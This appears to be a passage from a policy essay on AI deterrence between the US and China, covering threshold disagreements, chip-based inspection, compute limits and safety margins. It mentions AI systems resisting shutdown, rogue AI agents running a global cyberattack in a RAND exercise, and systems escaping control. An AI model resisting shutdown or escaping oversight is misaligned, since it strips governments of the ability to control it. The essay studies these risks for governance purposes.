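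In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a response to the MAIM proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that the difficulty of knowing when to act could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers describes how such a balance might fail. Each government reasons that its rival will attack if the rival thinks that government is close to superintelligence, and that it should therefore attack first. Each also knows that the other can reason the same way, so an attack could happen even if neither side was close and neither believed the other was.

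Spying to get a clearer picture of a rival's progress is risky, because the spies can also steal the methods behind it, and the rival may be unable to tell which was the aim.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the RAND critics that threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance is self-defence, because it helps preserve a balance of power. Self-defence may well be the motive, but a state that sabotages its rival to stop a project the rival doesn't have will still start a conflict.

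Estimates of position also affect how much a state fears that its rival will win. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy. The outcome would depend on the gap in capabilities, and China would be unlikely to lose its power if its systems remained nearly as good. A Chinese government that overestimated the gap could therefore feel pressed to race even if it agreed with Washington about the risk of loss of control.

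Mazarr finds that neither side seems to expect a decisive defeat soon. Americans assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. If this is right, the present calm depends partly on each side's beliefs about its position, and a single surprise could upset it.

### The case for confidence

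The states' confidence determines how much they can disagree before restraint fails. In the opening example, B could place the line only as high as 116 before it took the step. With a spread of 40, it could place the line as high as 133. With a spread of 10, both states would take the step even if they agreed that the line was at 110.

Confidence also determines whether evidence can shrink the other disagreements, because a very confident state hardly moves its estimate after a test.

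A RAND exercise suggests how firm beliefs might affect a real decision. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had to respond to an "AGI". Their estimates of that time depended on how each defined the technology. Those who thought it gave an advantage to whoever got there first wanted a more aggressive response, and carrying it out would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, where a doubtful official would normally get a hearing.

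But confidence does harm only when the estimate is mistaken. If B put the line at 95 instead of 110, halving its spread from 20 to 10 would raise the risk it saw from 0.60 to 0.69 and make it more determined to hold. A government certain that danger was near would be a very reliable partner in restraint.

### What inspection can settle

There are more practical tools for correcting mistakes about position than mistakes about threshold or confidence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier paper on verification lists what governments would need to know: where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI systems can do. Chips are a natural place to start, because inspectors can count them.

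*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which developers can train large models across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. It concludes that states can't yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

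One version of their scheme works like this:

1. The inspected state installs special hardware in its data centres, for instance in the network equipment. Both sides check this hardware.
2. The hardware records cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that tie the state to particular data without revealing the data.
3. The two states build and guard a neutral data centre whose contents neither can read.
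4. The inspected state later submits the real data there. The centre checks the data against the commitments, runs the inspector's secret tests and releases only the results.

Harack and colleagues think this hardware might take only months to design and deploy. Building new checks into the AI chips themselves would take several years, and an inspector can't verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is still hopeful that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

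Undeclared projects are the hardest to rule out. A state can demonstrate a capability it has, but it can't easily prove that it has no secret laboratory. Inspectors can limit how large a hidden project could be by counting chips. If a country had a million chips and inspectors had accounted for 970,000, at most 30,000 could be running a hidden project, unless the country had made more in secret.

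States may also refuse inspections for reasons other than hiding cheating. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign attack. An inspection can also reveal that a government has been bluffing about its strength.

Notification could help when something has already gone wrong. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior American officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI that nobody controlled. A quick admission from Beijing that it had lost control of the system could have prevented retaliation, but only if Washington believed it. A government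 that had launched the attack deliberately could send the same message. The incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September would therefore work better if investigators could check the sender's account.

None of this shows where the danger begins. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that, ideally, states might allow a system only after an international body had approved its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. But it says AI safety is too poorly understood for that, so it uses the amount of training computation as a substitute. Inspectors could confirm that a developer had stayed below a computation limit without knowing whether the limit was set at the right level.

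### When inspection reveals a close race

Inspection can also make restraint harder. In some race models, rivals who learn that they are evenly matched cut back on safety to get ahead, and the United States and China may be closer than Washington says. Trump put the American lead at about a year, but Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. An official who had supported restraint because a year seemed a comfortable lead might oppose it if inspectors confirmed the shorter figure.

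The neutral data centre could partly solve this problem by reporting whether a state had obeyed a limit without revealing how advanced its systems were. In the first section's position case, A mistakenly placed B at 105 instead of 85 and so put the risk from B's systems at 0.39. If the centre certified only that B was below 90, A's estimate would fall to about 0.007, though A still wouldn't know B's exact position.

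Real capability has no such index, so a certificate would have to cover something like training computation, which is a weaker guide to capability. The certificate would also hide less if both states were very close to the limit, because each could guess that the other was too.

### Evidence that both sides could use

To agree on the threshold, the two governments would need evidence about the technology itself. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already share knowledge of AI risks verifiably, as long as the sender considered the risk of misuse tolerable. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, likewise sees room for technical cooperation on the safety of advanced systems and standard ways to assess them. But Werbach doubts that either country would give up AI that could find new ways into enemy computers or recruit spies. Tests of whether a system resists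 being switched off should be easier to share than tests of how well it hacks, although a system that is good at resisting shutdown may well be good at hacking, and vice versa.

A joint experiment would be most useful if scientists from both sides wrote down beforehand what each result would mean. Otherwise the same result might drive their estimates further apart. The neutral data centre might suit such experiments. Harack and colleagues designed it to check compliance, but it could presumably also let each country test the other's models without obtaining them.

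Shared incident data would show whether failures become more serious as systems become more capable, which neither government can judge well from its own laboratories. The data might still mislead if they came from systems too weak to escape control, because even many minor failures would reveal little about how capable a system must be before a severe failure becomes likely.

Scientists from the two countries produce some joint assessments. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes how this work grew while official cooperation collapsed. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held twelve rounds of talks since 2019 and published a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The glossary seems more useful now that one government calls all AI "super intelligence".

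China Focus also claims that AI has no equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). This is only partly true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence on a similar model, but it doesn't bind governments in the way the IPCC's summaries do. Governments approve those summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later.

Research of this kind rarely reaches policymakers. In Washington, the researchers who meet Chinese colleagues have little contact with the experts who brief Congress. Chinese institutes are closer to their government, so their findings reach officials more easily, but that closeness makes Western colleagues wonder whether a Chinese co-author is speaking for the state. China Focus suggests giving the researchers direct contacts in each country's standards body and recruiting more of them into government.

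Even a well-connected joint assessment might change few minds. The sceptics in the eight-week project on AI risk barely changed their views, and a head of government would spend far less time on the subject than they did.

### Published ranges and agreed safety margins

Governments could publish ranges for the danger threshold instead of reassuring or alarming phrases. Each could then see whether it faced a confident opponent or one that was also unsure. This would take little effort. But a government could publish a range it didn't believe, and publishing a range wouldn't make a confident government doubt itself.

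Two sides with different estimates can still agree on a safety margin by accepting a limit well short of where the more worried side thinks the danger begins. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty does this with training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set these limits conservatively because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Developers had already passed the upper limit by then, since DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

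The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in about two weeks and the upper limit in about four years. The 30,000 chips missing from the earlier inspection example would reach the upper limit in less than a day, so accounting for 97% of a country's chips would be far from enough.

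A fixed limit on computation also becomes less safe over time. If better algorithms tripled each year what developers could achieve with the same computation, after two years a run at the upper limit would match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. The draft therefore also restricts some research on algorithms. Inspectors would have to check those restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which is much less precise than counting chips. The OpenAI proposal that Constantin reports would instead let the limit rise as safety improved, but someone would still have to decide when the safeguards were good enough.

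*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that AGI might not emerge all at once or visibly. That favours limits on inputs such as computation, which inspectors can measure whether or not anyone recognises AGI when it arrives. CNAS recommends tracking these inputs and opening a channel with China, but also preparing to steal the technology if China develops it first. A margin would have to hold while both governments were preparing for such theft.

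The more sceptical state gives up the most capability when rivals agree to a safety margin. Suppose state A estimates the danger threshold at 110 and state B estimates it at 130, both with a spread of 20. With a break-even risk of 0.2, A accepts steps up to about 93 and B up to about 113. If they agree on A's limit of 93, B gives up 20 points of capability that it considers worth the risk. If B's spread were 10, it would accept steps up to about 122 and so give up 28 points. The more certain B is that the danger is distant, the more A would probably have to offer in return.

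### A conditional ranking

A confident disagreement about the threshold probably does the most lasting damage, because it leaves one side with no reason of its own to hold back and little reason to accept inspections or a burdensome safety margin. If both governments believe that the danger is serious and near, a mistake about position becomes the greater threat, because one false alarm could end their restraint in days. Differences in confidence do the least harm on their own. But restraint can survive a large disagreement about the threshold if both states' estimates have wide enough ranges, so in practice confidence determines how much that disagreement matters.

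The order changes when the disagreements are ranked by how easily governments can correct them. Disagreement about position looks the easiest to correct, since engineers have a fair idea of what inspection equipment to build. A safety margin can partly make up for overconfidence but doesn't cure it, and estimates of the threshold may change only as evidence accumulates. It could therefore make sense to begin with inspection even while the threshold is the bigger problem. The equipment would take years to install, and the two governments might need it soon after they became worried. States refused to conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved verification, which took decades.

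The most serious objection to this ranking is that restraint may depend less on estimates of danger than on what a state hopes to gain, which RAND's race model weighs against the perceived risks. In the opening example, both states held because they put the risk at 0.31. If a successful step were worth 2 to them instead of 1, their break-even risk would rise to 0.33 and both would take the step, with no disagreement to correct. If they considered a loss of control 19 times as bad as success was good, the break-even risk would be 0.05 and B would hold in every row of the table.

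The ranking therefore doesn't apply when the stakes are so high that every state holds back, or so tempting that every state steps forward. The expected gain depends partly on estimates of the rival, so a government that exaggerates its rival's progress will also exaggerate the value of speed. But a government that understands the danger and would still rather gamble on dominance than settle for parity hasn't made a factual mistake. To restrain it, the other side would have to make winning matter less, for instance by guaranteeing both countries a share of the benefits whoever builds the system first.
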